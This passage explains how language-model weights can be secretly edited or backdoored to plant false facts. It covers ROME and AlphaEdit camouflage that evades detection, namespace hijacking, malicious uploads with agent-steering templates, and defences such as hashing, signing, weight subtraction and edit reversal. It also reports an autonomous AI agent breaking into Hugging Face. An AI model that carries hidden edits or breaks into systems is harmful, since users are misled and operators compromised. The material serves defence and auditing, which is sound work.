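A benchmark can detect an edit if the edit also changes behaviour that the benchmark measures. In one of their experiments, after a single edit that planted a biased statement, for example that people who struggle with maths are women, Llama3-8b gave more biased answers on a fairness benchmark, including on questions about race and religion. But the size of the effect varied a lot between planted sentences, with standard deviations of up to about 15 points for rank-one edits, so a tester who saw a moderately high bias score could not tell whether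 an edit had caused it.

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a different source of misinformation and averaged the scores over five successive edits. With rank-one edits, Llama3-8B went from 62.20 to 61.10 on BoolQ, from 33.00 to 31.90 on NaturalQuestions and from 85.20 to 83.90 on NLI, and stayed at 99.60 on GSM8K. On Llama2-7B the largest change was 0.8 points. These results confirm that a few successive edits change the scores little more than one does. The confirmation is only partly independent, because the paper's rows for biased statements match those of Chen and colleagues to the second decimal place and should not count as a second measurement.

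In the same paper, Mao and colleagues checked whether the edited models kept their old answers to questions that the edit should not have affected. After rank-one edits, Llama3-8B kept only 41.72% of them. The four benchmark totals still hardly changed, probably because many of these questions are close to the edited subject, which the benchmarks rarely cover.

Benchmark scores do fall when editing breaks the model as a whole, and a low score is a good reason to reject a copy, whoever caused it. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* reports that GPT-2 XL scored 21.0% on MMLU both before editing and after 10 edits with a method called PMET, but 10.8% after 20 edits and zero after 50. With another method, MEND, it still scored 21.0% after 1,000 edits. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so GPT-2 XL showed no knowledge on this test even before editing, and we can't infer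 much from an unchanged score about whether the edits did harm. MEMIT also left the MMLU score flat after 1,000 edits, but it halved the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 3.8% to 1.9%.

### How people choose models

Benchmarks are designed to compare the abilities of untampered models, not to detect tampering, and Hugging Face does not require a minimum score for an upload. It still matters that benchmarks can miss an altered fact, because the evidence on how people choose models suggests that many have no other check between finding a model and using it.

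*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models on Hugging Face, using 66,909 models from a crawl of the whole site in February 2026. Users can sort the site's search results by downloads or likes. Popular models had longer model cards (a median of 451 words against 234, with popularity measured by downloads), more code examples, and more links to papers and code. They were about as likely as unpopular models to have benchmark results reported in their metadata. The study can't show that long cards cause popularity, and the download counts include automatic downloads by other software. But an impostor can get the same text, examples and links by copying the original's card.

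Downloads and likes are poor guides even to quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) warns against choosing by them alone, because popular models do not always perform better, and nor do well-documented ones. Wu and colleagues found that quantised models made up 14.7% of the most-liked models and 31.1% of the less-liked group. Someone looking for a quantised copy, the kind of model most likely to come from a stranger, will often have few likes to go by.

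The engineers interviewed for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) looked for models that were easy to use and had suitable training data, and some compared several models on their own task. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer scientists, seven of whom relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards. All eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough aid to narrow the choice, and most then tried out the models themselves. The participants from systems and privacy research also wanted leaderboards to show where a model comes from. Eight people recruited mostly through one university can't represent a profession, but even these computer science researchers chose models largely by word of mouth.

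Benchmark scores may influence local governments more strongly. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the City of Amsterdam built its own overview of language models. In interviews, 18 people working for the city, including data scientists and policymakers, could not say what a raw score meant for their work. They also said that seeing raw scores would incline them to pick the model with the highest one. The city's overview therefore converts scores into ratings from one to five. To save computing, it bases its factuality rating on 100 carefully selected questions from each benchmark. This is a sensible way to compare more than 30 models, but if one question in a million touches an altered fact, 100 questions chosen without regard to it have a 0.01% chance of including one. A policymaker could easily take a high factuality rating to mean that the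 model's facts are correct.

These studies show that people rely on reputation, scores and a quick trial when choosing between models. An edited copy can do well on all three. None of the studies covered how people choose between copies of the same model, and they don't show that anyone has mistaken a benchmark for an integrity check.

### What a pass mark would do

Hubs could still introduce a minimum score, but Huynh and Hardouin's copy, which differed from the original by 0.1% on ToxiGen, was meant to show that this would fail. To estimate how badly, suppose a hub tests every upload that claims to be a copy of a model with a true score of 70%. It draws 14,042 fresh questions each time, so that no uploader can train on them, and refuses any copy that scores below a pass mark. Honest copies are exactly as good as the original, but their scores vary with a standard error of 0.39 points because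 the questions vary. Suppose also, in the hub's favour, that each set includes one question about the altered fact, so that the altered copy scores 0.007 points lower on average. The last column adds an honest copy that careless quantisation has made two points worse.

| Pass mark | Honest copies refused (false alarms) | Altered copies refused | Altered copies admitted (misses) | Copies two points worse refused |
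|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 49.3% | nearly 100% |
| 69.5% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 89.9% | nearly 100% |
| 69.0% | 0.49% | 0.51% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

Raising the pass mark refuses more altered copies, but it refuses honest copies at almost the same rate. With a mark of 69.5%, the hub would refuse about 9.8% of honest copies and 10.1% of altered ones. Refusing a tenth of all uploads at random would catch altered copies about as well. The last column shows that the same gate is very good at keeping out damaged models, which is a reasonable goal for a hub.

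Real edits can lower a score by more than 0.007 points, as the BoolQ results show, but a pass mark still wouldn't reliably catch tampering. With a pass mark of 60.5% on BoolQ, Chen and colleagues' average copy with planted misinformation would have passed at 61.12%, while their average copy with a corrected error would have failed at 59.92%.

A hub could reduce the false alarms by giving every upload the same questions, since an unchanged copy would then get the same score each time. It would have to keep those questions secret, because an attacker could otherwise tune the altered model to them and regain any points the edit had lost. Seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed said that developers can tune a model to a fixed public test.

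## Checking where the file came from

A user can detect any change to a model's weights by comparing the file's hash with the hash of the developer's release. Computing the hash takes a few minutes and doesn't require running the model. Benchmarks can miss a change because they only sample the model's answers. The hard part is making sure the reference hash really comes from the developer, so the check starts with the account and takes four steps.

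| Step | What it rules out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the account name | An upload by an imitator | Someone else may have taken over the genuine account or its name |
| Fix the revision, one saved version of the files | Any later change | The chosen version may already be bad |
| Compare the hashes | Any difference from the developer's file | The reference hash may come from the attacker |
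| Verify the signature, where one exists | A replacement by anyone who can't sign as the developer | The developer's own file may contain falsehoods |

### The account name

Huynh and Hardouin's imitation of EleutherAI's account name left out one letter, but later imitators have used names with no misspelling. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a model that finds personal information in text. Its genuine name is "openai/privacy-filter" (The Hacker News, 2026), and the imitation that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 was named "Open-OSS/privacy-filter". Anyone can use the same model name after the slash, and "Open-OSS" is a believable account name for a company whose open models include GPT-OSS. The imitation's model card also linked to OpenAI's real documentation.

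Attackers also use the names of models that do not exist yet. The larger of the two November 2026 campaigns that Düzgün found came from the account Mir2k. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), 12 of the 14 repositories the account created on 22 November were empty placeholders named after models that people expected soon. Someone searching for one of those models on its release day might have found the placeholder first. HiddenLayer traced six more malicious repositories to the account anthfu, with names such as "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" and "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF". The second name is not obviously false, because strangers often upload quantised copies of Qwen models.

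Reading the name letter by letter may not expose a fake, because a capital I and a small L look the same in many fonts, and the small L at the end of "EleutherAl" is easy to miss. It is safer to start from the developer's own website or paper and follow its link to the hub. An old account isn't necessarily trustworthy either. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog traced 3,501 fake pages to 175 Hugging Face accounts. The owners had registered most of the accounts a year before they created the pages, all on a single day.

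### Names that change hands

A model listed under the correct name may still come from the wrong person, because anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), published by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, gives the invented example of an organisation called DentalAI that publishes a model for finding cavities in dental images. Other people build the model into their software, which stops working if DentalAI deletes its account. If an attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model under the old title, the software works again but runs the attacker's model.

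A sale of the company can hide the switch. Suppose the buyer moves the model to its own account and then deletes DentalAI's. The hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the software keeps working and nobody has a reason to update it. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect ends and the software fetches the attacker's file without interruption.

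Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers run Hugging Face models and puts a green tick beside those it has verified. Several models with a tick were listed under account names that no longer existed on the hub. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of those names and uploaded a model containing a program that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, which was isolated and had limited permissions. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed the programs afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that load models by names anyone could register.

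These tests delivered malicious code, but the same route would work equally well for altered weights. It might work better, because a security team can notice a machine connecting to an unknown server, while a model that gives a wrong dose generates no unusual traffic.

Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans daily for models whose authors are no longer on the hub and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no change by either company and say the risk remains. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* also reports a countermeasure only at Google. Hugging Face does not appear to have announced since then that it retires the names of deleted accounts. According to an earlier reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, the hub does not remove inactive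 accounts or transfer their names, but this concerns accounts that still exist.

### Fixing the revision

Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, which keeps every earlier version of its files. Git identifies each saved version, called a commit, by a string of 40 characters that it computes from the contents. Software that loads a model by name alone usually fetches the newest version. Saraf and Balassiano advise users to pin the revision, which means specifying one commit.

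Pinning a download to a specific commit protects users when an attacker reuses a deleted repository's name. The attacker's repository does not contain the old commit, so the download fails with an error instead of delivering the attacker's model. If the attacker had copied the old history into the new repository, the user would get the genuine files.

Pinning also protects users from later malicious changes, but not from anything already in the pinned version, so they have to check that version itself. The two Mir2k models had a Windows program hidden at the end of the file. Their chat templates were clean until 26 November, when the uploader replaced them with malicious ones. ThreatRoundup's account implies that a user who had pinned the first version would never have received the malicious template. That user would still have had the hidden program on disk.

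For important uses, Saraf and Balassiano recommend that organisations keep a copy of the checked model in their own storage, so they no longer depend on the hub. They also advise them to search their code for model names, including in default settings and comments, where an abandoned name can go unnoticed for years.

### Comparing the hashes

The usual hash function for model files is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. A tiny change to the input gives an unrelated result. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An attacker would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ variants of an altered model to find one with the same hash as the original, so a full match is conclusive in practice. Matching only the first eight characters takes about four billion tries, which is feasible, so it is safer to have the computer compare all 64.

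Hugging Face shows the SHA-256 hash of each large file on that file's page, and common operating systems include a tool that computes the same hash for a file on disk. Large models come in several files, and the user has to check each one. The GGUF format stores the chat template in the same file as the weights, so one hash covers both. As Düzgün explains, models in the Safetensors format keep the template in a separate file, so a user who hashed only the weights would miss an altered template.

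The reference hash must come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. A hash from the suspect copy's own page will match that copy, which shows only that the download arrived complete. For a copy from another account, the natural reference is the genuine repository's page. HiddenLayer found that a script in the false Privacy Filter had a function that was named as though it verified the files' integrity but fetched malware.

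That page doesn't help if someone has broken into the developer's account or the hub itself. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July 2026 and obtained internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had modified any public model. A user who had saved a model's hashes before July could check this for that model, without relying on the company, by comparing them with the current ones. A list of hashes on the developer's own website allows the same check.

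A stranger's quantised copy has no counterpart in the developer's release, so its hash can't match anything there. The simplest solution is often to download the original, check its hash and quantise it oneself. This avoids relying on the stranger, but the original takes up about 16 GB of disk space for a model with eight billion weights at the usual 16 bits each. When that isn't practical, the remaining option is to compare the copy's weights with the original's, which the next section covers.

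### Signatures

A signature lets users check mathematically who vouched for a file, so they don't have to search for a trustworthy hash. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the hashes. Anyone with the matching public key can check that only that private key could have produced it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software computes a hash for every file in the model and signs a list of the hashes. The signature comes with the model as a separate file. To verify the model, the user's machine computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed list. Verification fails if a file has been altered or is missing.

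Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, so the software can use Sigstore, a free public service, instead of a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as a company account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a key for a few minutes. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where developers can look for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

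The user still has to decide in advance whose signature to accept. Mithril could have signed its altered copy of GPT-J-6B under its own identity, and the signature would have been valid. Checking only that a valid signature exists therefore gives no protection against an attacker who has their own account. An attacker can also choose a signer identity that resembles a trusted one, just as they can with an account name.

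Some large developers sign their models. NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, and IBM began supplying signature files with its Granite 4.0 models later that year. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their commits but does not require it, so a missing signature is not suspicious by itself. It is suspicious when the developer signs its releases and a supposedly identical copy lacks the signature.

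### What known malicious uploads contained

The malicious uploads that security researchers reported on the hub in 2026 did their harm through programs, links or altered templates. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed model from Alibaba's Qwen2 family that contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte file that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine. The repository had been up for three days, and the hub's scanners had either found no problem or not yet run.

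A larger campaign with the same disguise followed in September. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises findings from the company Pluto Security, which traced 31 repositories to seven accounts. The attacker presented them as small test models for people who run servers with graphics cards. If a user allowed the model's own Python code to run, the malicious code ran before the model loaded. The most popular repository again held no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's scanners missed it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats. After the hub deleted the first accounts, 19 new repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimated that the attacker earned about $5,000.

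| Date in 2026 | Disguise | What it delivered | Downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | A Qwen2 model | Remote control of the machine | 108 | *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* |
| May | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Theft of passwords and browser sessions | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | HiddenLayer |
| September to October | Small Qwen2 test models | Cryptocurrency mining, some remote control | Over 32,000 | Antipov |
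| November | "Uncensored" models | A hidden Windows program, or a template that steers AI agents | 2,428 by 27 November | Düzgün |
| November | Game cheats | Links to a program that stole passwords | Not reported | TechRadar |

The download counts do not show the number of victims, because one person or program can download a file many times. The count for the five models in Düzgün's scan was still rising after publication, and *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) puts it at 2,807 when Hugging Face took the models down.

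Düzgün's scan, the widest search of the hub so far, looked at the parts where programs and instructions can be hidden, including 572,184 chat templates. It did not examine the weights, which avoided a very large download. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the scanned repositories had GGUF files, which together held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Downloading that much at one gigabit per second would take about eight months.

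To detect an altered fact, even a scanner that read every weight would need the correct original model for each copy and a way to tell an edit from ordinary fine-tuning or quantisation.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of users finding a model in circulation whose weights someone had secretly altered to spread a falsehood. Mithril's demonstration, which carried a warning on its page, is still the closest. Openly altered weights are common, though. Hobbyists publish "abliterated" models, with weights changed so that they refuse fewer requests, and one of Mir2k's two uploads carried that label. The hash of such a copy never matches the original's, so the mismatch doesn't show whether someone also edited a fact.

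There may be no known cases because hardly anyone looks for such edits and the victims may never notice, or because the attackers in the table mostly wanted passwords, computing power or cryptocurrency, which a false fact wouldn't get them. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation matters more. Someone downloading from a stranger is probably more likely to get malware than a false fact. Checking the source protects against both, so it is worth doing for every download. The slower searches for edits and triggers make most sense where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

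### Trusting the signer

A signature shows who published a model, not whether its contents are accurate. A developer can sign a model that learned falsehoods from poisoned training data, or one that an employee altered before release, and no hash or signature will reveal the fault. Checking the source still helps against the attack described here, which comes from outsiders. Anyone with an account can upload a tampered copy, while tampering with the signed original requires access to the developer's systems. A falsehood may also go unnoticed in a stranger's copy with forty downloads. A verified original has far more users, all running identical files, so when one of them finds a false answer, the rest can be warned.

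Signatures are less useful for checking fine-tunes and quantised copies. A stranger's signature on a quantised copy only ties the file to the stranger. It doesn't show that the stranger started from the genuine model or changed nothing else. The user could try to repeat the work and compare the results, but Huynh and Hardouin pointed out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce a model's exact weights by retraining it.

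Mithril's AICert is meant to fill this gap with hardware. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records the hashes of the software the machine starts and signs the record with a key that never leaves the chip. AICert uses these chips to produce a certificate linking the hash of the finished weights to the hashes of the training program and its data. Suppose a school fine-tunes GPT-J-6B on its history lessons with AICert and uploads the result. A user could then check that training started from EleutherAI's original model and that the program and lessons were those the school published. If someone later edited the weights to change a fact about the moon landing, the file's hash would no longer match the certificate.

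An AICert certificate would still match if the training data said that Gagarin had walked on the moon. The certificate is useful because people can read the training data, which they can't do with weights, but the developer must publish the data and somebody must look at it. The user must also trust the maker of the chip and whoever runs the machine. No major developer appears to publish AICert certificates with its models, so for now this is more an idea for developers than a check that a downloader can run.

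### The EU's legal duty

For some uses, the law also requires protection against tampering. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks including model poisoning, which the article describes as the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. This description fits a tampered model well if a company downloads it and fine-tunes it for its own product. It fits less well if the company uses the model unchanged, but the general duty to resist outside interference would still be relevant.

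The article does not mention hashes or signatures and leaves the choice of measures to the provider. The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as some medical devices and software that grades students. It would not normally cover a chatbot that answers history questions, but it may well cover a tool that recommends drug doses. The duty falls on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, so a hospital that builds its own dosing tool on a downloaded model could have the duty itself.

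The Act's rules for the high-risk uses it lists, such as grading, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to move these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

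## Searching the weights for an edited fact

When the hash of a suspect copy doesn't match the original's, the user can find exactly where the two differ. Each matrix in the copy should have a counterpart in the original with the same dimensions, and subtracting one from the other shows which entries changed. The comparison needs disk space for both files, but the user doesn't have to run either model or guess which question would reveal the altered fact.

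If all the differences are zero, the weights match the original's and any change is elsewhere in the file, for example in the chat template of a GGUF file. For Mithril's copy, the differences would be zero except in one matrix, the W of a single middle layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, each with its own W, and fine-tuning usually changes many of them at once.

### The mark of a rank-one edit

A checker can examine a changed matrix further through its singular values. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, sorted from largest to smallest, and each singular value is the size of one of these pieces. GPT-J's W has up to 4,096 pieces. If someone edited W with ROME, the difference between the edited and original matrices has only one, so only one of its singular values is not zero.

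In the toy model from earlier, the edit added this matrix to W:

[[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

The difference consists of a single piece, the column (0, 1) multiplied by the row (0.6, 0.8), with a singular value of 1. The row points in the same direction as (3, 4), the key of the edited subject. The column's first entry is 0, so the edit changed only the second number of the value. The subtraction therefore recovers which subject the editor chose and how its value changed, but only as numbers, not yet as words.

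This was the simple case, where C, the matrix of statistics about ordinary keys, was the identity. With C = [[9, 0], [0, 4]], the added matrix was [[0, 0], [0.33, 1]], whose nonzero row points along (1, 3) instead of the subject's key. Multiplying the difference by C recovers the key, (3, 4), since 0.33 × 9 ≈ 3 and 1 × 4 = 4. The user can estimate C by running ordinary text through the original model.

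Model files store weights at limited precision, so the remaining singular values are tiny instead of exactly zero. The user looks for one value far larger than the others.

### From the pattern to a name

Sun and colleagues turned this arithmetic into a method for naming the edited subject, and they present it as a privacy leak. Suppose a developer removes a person's phone number from a model by editing the weights, and both versions are public. Anyone who subtracts one from the other can work out whose number it was. The researchers point out that auditors can use the same method to check what an edit was for. It has five steps:

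1. Subtract the original's matrix from the copy's, in the earliest layer that changed, and count the singular values that are clearly above zero. This gives the number of edited facts.
2. Multiply the difference by C and find the directions along which its rows point.
3. Put each name from a list of candidate subjects into a neutral sentence, such as "The mother tongue of ... is", and record the key that the original model computes for it.
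4. Score each candidate from 0 to 1 by how closely its key lines up with the directions from step 2.
5. Put the best-scoring names into many different question templates and compare how certain the two models are of the next word. The edited question tends to be the one where the copy has become much more certain than the original.

In the toy model, the edited subject scores 1, while the keys (6, 0) and (4, −2) score 0.6 and 0.18. The neutral sentence would give the subject a slightly different key, say (3.1, 3.9), but this still scores above 0.999. The method works because a subject's key changes little between sentences.

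Sun and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made five single ROME edits per model from each of two sets of facts, 30 in all, and the method ranked the right subject first out of 2,000 candidates every time. With so few edits, the true success rate could still be about 90%. The batches of MEMIT edits give more reliable estimates. The table shows the share of subjects the method found after 100 simultaneous edits from CounterFact, next to the share found by a simpler method that compares only the two models' answers to the neutral sentence.

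| Model | Found from the weights | Found from the answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 95% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 94% | 59% |

For a single edit, comparing the two models' answers worked almost as well as comparing their weights, failing on one of the 30. A user who can run both models but finds the matrix arithmetic difficult could therefore start by asking both about the same list of names.

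Finding the question is harder than finding the subject. For the single edits from CounterFact, the right template ranked first out of 1,000 in 7 of 15 cases and in the top 20 in all 15. A person can read 20 questions in a minute and then ask both models each one.

The method can only find a subject that is on the list. Lengthening the list to ten million candidates, mostly people's names from the film database IMDb, lowered the share of subjects found on Llama 3 only slightly, from 99% to 96%. But searching a list of names would not have found Mithril's edit, because its subject was a description, "the first man on the moon". A hospital would want its list to include drug names and phrases like "the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen".

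An editor can also disguise the subject. Sun and colleagues developed a camouflage that mixes the keys of unrelated subjects into the change. On single edits, the strongest version moved the true subject from first place to an average of 17th on CounterFact and 30th on the other set of facts, and the model still gave the false answer nearly every time. They also proved that a user cannot tell from the change in the weights alone whether an editor used the camouflage. The edit itself is still detectable, because the matrix differs from the original's by a rank-one change, and the subject is close enough to the top for a patient user to find.

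Someone deciding whether to use a copy doesn't need to identify the subject of the edited fact. An unexplained rank-one change in a file presented as the original is reason enough to delete the file and download the genuine one. The subject's identity matters more to a hub or developer who wants to warn people who have already relied on the copy.

### Copies that differ everywhere

Sun and colleagues assume that the edit is the only difference between the two models. This is true if someone changed one fact and uploaded the result as the original, but most copies on a hub have been quantised, fine-tuned or merged, which changes weights throughout the model.

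Quantisation is the easiest to deal with. A 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of 16 levels, so nearly every entry is slightly off. To compare it with the original, the user converts the levels back into ordinary numbers and subtracts. Counting the non-zero singular values no longer works, because rounding errors make them all non-zero. But rounding errors are roughly random and spread over all the pieces, while an edit is concentrated in one.

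A rough calculation shows how much this helps. In a matrix with m rows and n columns of random errors of typical size σ, the largest singular value is about

σ(√m + √n)

For GPT-J's W, with 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, the largest singular value of the rounding errors is about σ(64 + 128) = 192σ. An edit whose typical change per entry is d has a singular value of d√(mn), here 8,192d. The edit stands out when 8,192d is larger than 192σ, so it could be visible even if d were some forty times smaller than the typical rounding error. Real rounding errors are not perfectly random, so this estimate is optimistic and needs testing on real quantised copies.

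If the uploader names the quantisation method, the user can also apply it to the original model and compare the two quantised files. Simple rounding gives the same result every time, so a difference in one matrix is suspicious. Some methods use sample text to decide how to round, and their results are hard to reproduce without the same text.

An edit is harder to find in a fine-tuned model because fine-tuning does not change the weights randomly. LoRA, a popular method that takes little compute, trains a small add-on for each of many matrices. Each add-on is a few columns multiplied by a few rows, so its difference from the original has a low rank, and a low rank alone is not a sign of tampering. If the fine-tune has added 16 pieces to every W and an attacker adds one more to a single W, the 17th piece is easy to miss. Some developers publish the add-on as a separate file. The user can then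 add it to the original model and subtract the result from the downloaded copy, and any remaining difference came from somewhere else. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that a separate add-on is easier to inspect and remove than a change within the main weights.

A merged model is an average of two or more others, often fine-tunes by different people. If one of two parents contains an edit, an equal merge keeps half of it. In the toy model, the subject's value would move by 2.5 instead of 5, which may or may not be enough to change the answer. The edit would still have rank one, but it would be mixed with half of the parents' other changes. To separate them, the user needs all the parents and has to check each one. Tanveer warns against assuming that a planted change survives later fine-tuning, merging or conversion, but it is also unsafe to assume that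 it disappears.

A checker can also learn what untampered fine-tunes look like and flag copies that don't fit the pattern, as *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) does for neural networks in general.

Subtraction also reveals tampering other than fact edits. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion weights, by changing about 5,600 of them (0.0002%). Subtracting the original weights showed the change clearly, but a check on singular values flagged only one of the two matrices involved.

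| What the subtraction shows | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No difference in any weight | Repackaged file or altered chat template | Compare the templates |
| One matrix with one large singular value | Rank-one edit | Reject the copy, or identify the subject |
| A few neighbouring layers, each with a handful of large singular values | MEMIT or a similar method | Reject the copy, or identify the subjects |
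| A small number of scattered entries | Deliberate tampering, possibly a backdoor | Reject the copy |
| Small errors in every matrix, without a pattern | Quantisation | Look for one singular value far above the rest |
| Low-rank changes in many layers | LoRA fine-tune | Add the published add-on to the original and subtract again |
| Large changes throughout | Full fine-tune or merge | Compare with the stated parents |

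An attacker's edit is hardest to find in the last two rows. Testing the answers of such a copy may be the only safe way to check it.

### Looking for an edit without the original

Sometimes no original is available to subtract, because the developer has withdrawn it or because the copy descends from a private fine-tune. A large edit may still show up in the suspect matrix itself. In the toy model, the original W has two singular values of 1. After the edit, W is [[1, 0], [0.6, 1.8]], with singular values of about 1.93 and 0.93. The largest piece now points along (0.41, 0.91), about 12 degrees from the subject's key.

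*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in real models. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of an edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the change ROME made, with a similarity of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In GPT-J the similarity was 0.77. In Llama 3 8B the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces, and none had a similarity above 0.37.

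They used this to build a signal for whether a matrix contains an edit. They took 100 random passages of Wikipedia text and had the model continue each by five tokens. Then they removed the largest piece from the matrix, then the two largest, and so on up to 15, and had the model continue the same passages each time. Removing a few pieces from a clean matrix rarely changed the continuation, but an edited matrix was more sensitive. The average number of different continuations per passage was:

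| Model | Clean matrix | Edited matrix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.37 | 2.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.36 | 1.84 |

The passages were unrelated to the edited fact, so the user doesn't have to guess its subject. But the numbers are averages, and Youssef and colleagues do not give a cut-off with a known rate of false alarms. The gap is also much smaller on the newer model. A user whose single Llama copy scored 1.6 could not tell whether it had been edited.

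The user also has to know which matrix to examine. In the GPT models this is easy, because more than 80% of the rows in the change ROME makes point the same way, which makes the rows of the edited matrix more alike. In GPT-2 XL, the average similarity between rows rose from about 0.0001 to at least 0.0055 for every type of fact tested. In Llama 3, about half the rows of the change point one way and half the other, so the effects cancel and the edited layer looks like the rest. The user would then have to check all 32 layers and would get more false alarms.

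A second tool recovers the false answer. Youssef and colleagues made 600 practice edits with known false answers. They put each edited matrix into the model in turn and trained the other weights in the same layer until the model responded to five meaningless placeholder tokens with that matrix's false answer. When given matrices it had not seen, the trained model produced the false answer for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model, and for 87% to nearly 100% when the edits concerned types of fact missing from the practice set. With r-ROME, a variant of ROME, the lowest figure was 85%.

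If the tool returned "Gagarin" for a suspect copy, the user would have a good idea of what to ask the model about. A separate classifier predicted the type of fact that had been edited, such as a person's employer or birthplace. It chose among 30 types and was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL but only 27% on Llama 3. Random guessing would be right less than 4% of the time.

Youssef and colleagues made the practice edits on the clean model. A user who doesn't have that model could only make them on the suspect copy, which already contains the attacker's edit, and it is unclear how well the tool would work in that case.

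The editing method matters even more. The tool recovered the false answer for 99% of MEND edits and for 91% of MEMIT edits on Qwen2.5 7B, but for only 66% of MEMIT edits on Mistral 7B. For AlphaEdit edits, it recovered just 2% on GPT-2 XL and 3% on Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit makes the false answer less dominant in the weights. An attacker has good reason to prefer AlphaEdit, which has been public for about two years.

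Simpler checks on the singular values can miss an edit. *DisarmRAG* (2025) examines an edited retriever, a model that finds relevant documents for a chatbot. The four largest pieces made up 9% of its matrices, the same share as in two clean retrievers, and the other statistics matched too. Tanveer's scanner for backdoors, which can also run without the original, gives false alarms instead. It labelled four of five tampered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". It can help an investigator decide where to look, but a user can't rely on it to confirm that a copy is safe.

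### Removing the edit

A user who has the original model can undo an edit by copying the original matrix back, or can just use the original. Youssef and colleagues found that they could often undo the edit without the original by permanently removing the largest pieces from the edited matrix. This method requires knowing which matrix was edited, but it needs no practice edits. They tested it on 310 ROME edits per model and counted how often the repaired model's next token matched the original model's. The table gives the best result for each model.

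| Model | Pieces removed | Original answer restored | False answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The best number of pieces to remove varies, and a user can't work it out without knowing the right answers, but removing 15 came within about a point and a half of the best result on every model. Removing the false answer was easier than restoring the original one. On GPT-J, nearly a fifth of the edits ended with an answer that was neither the attacker's nor the original's. Across the four models, some of the changed answers were harmless variations, such as "footballer" for "soccer player" on GPT-2 XL, but in one Llama example, a singer whom the original called Canadian became American.

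Removing 15 of a matrix's thousands of pieces should do little damage to the rest of the model. On six standard language tests, the repaired Llama models did as well as the edited ones.

AlphaEdit's edits are again difficult to undo. On Llama 3, Youssef and colleagues had to remove 2,162 pieces, more than half of the matrix, and this restored the original answer only 64% of the time. On GPT-2 XL, removing 475 pieces restored it 81% of the time. For MEMIT edits on Qwen2.5, removing pieces restored the original answer at most 55% of the time.

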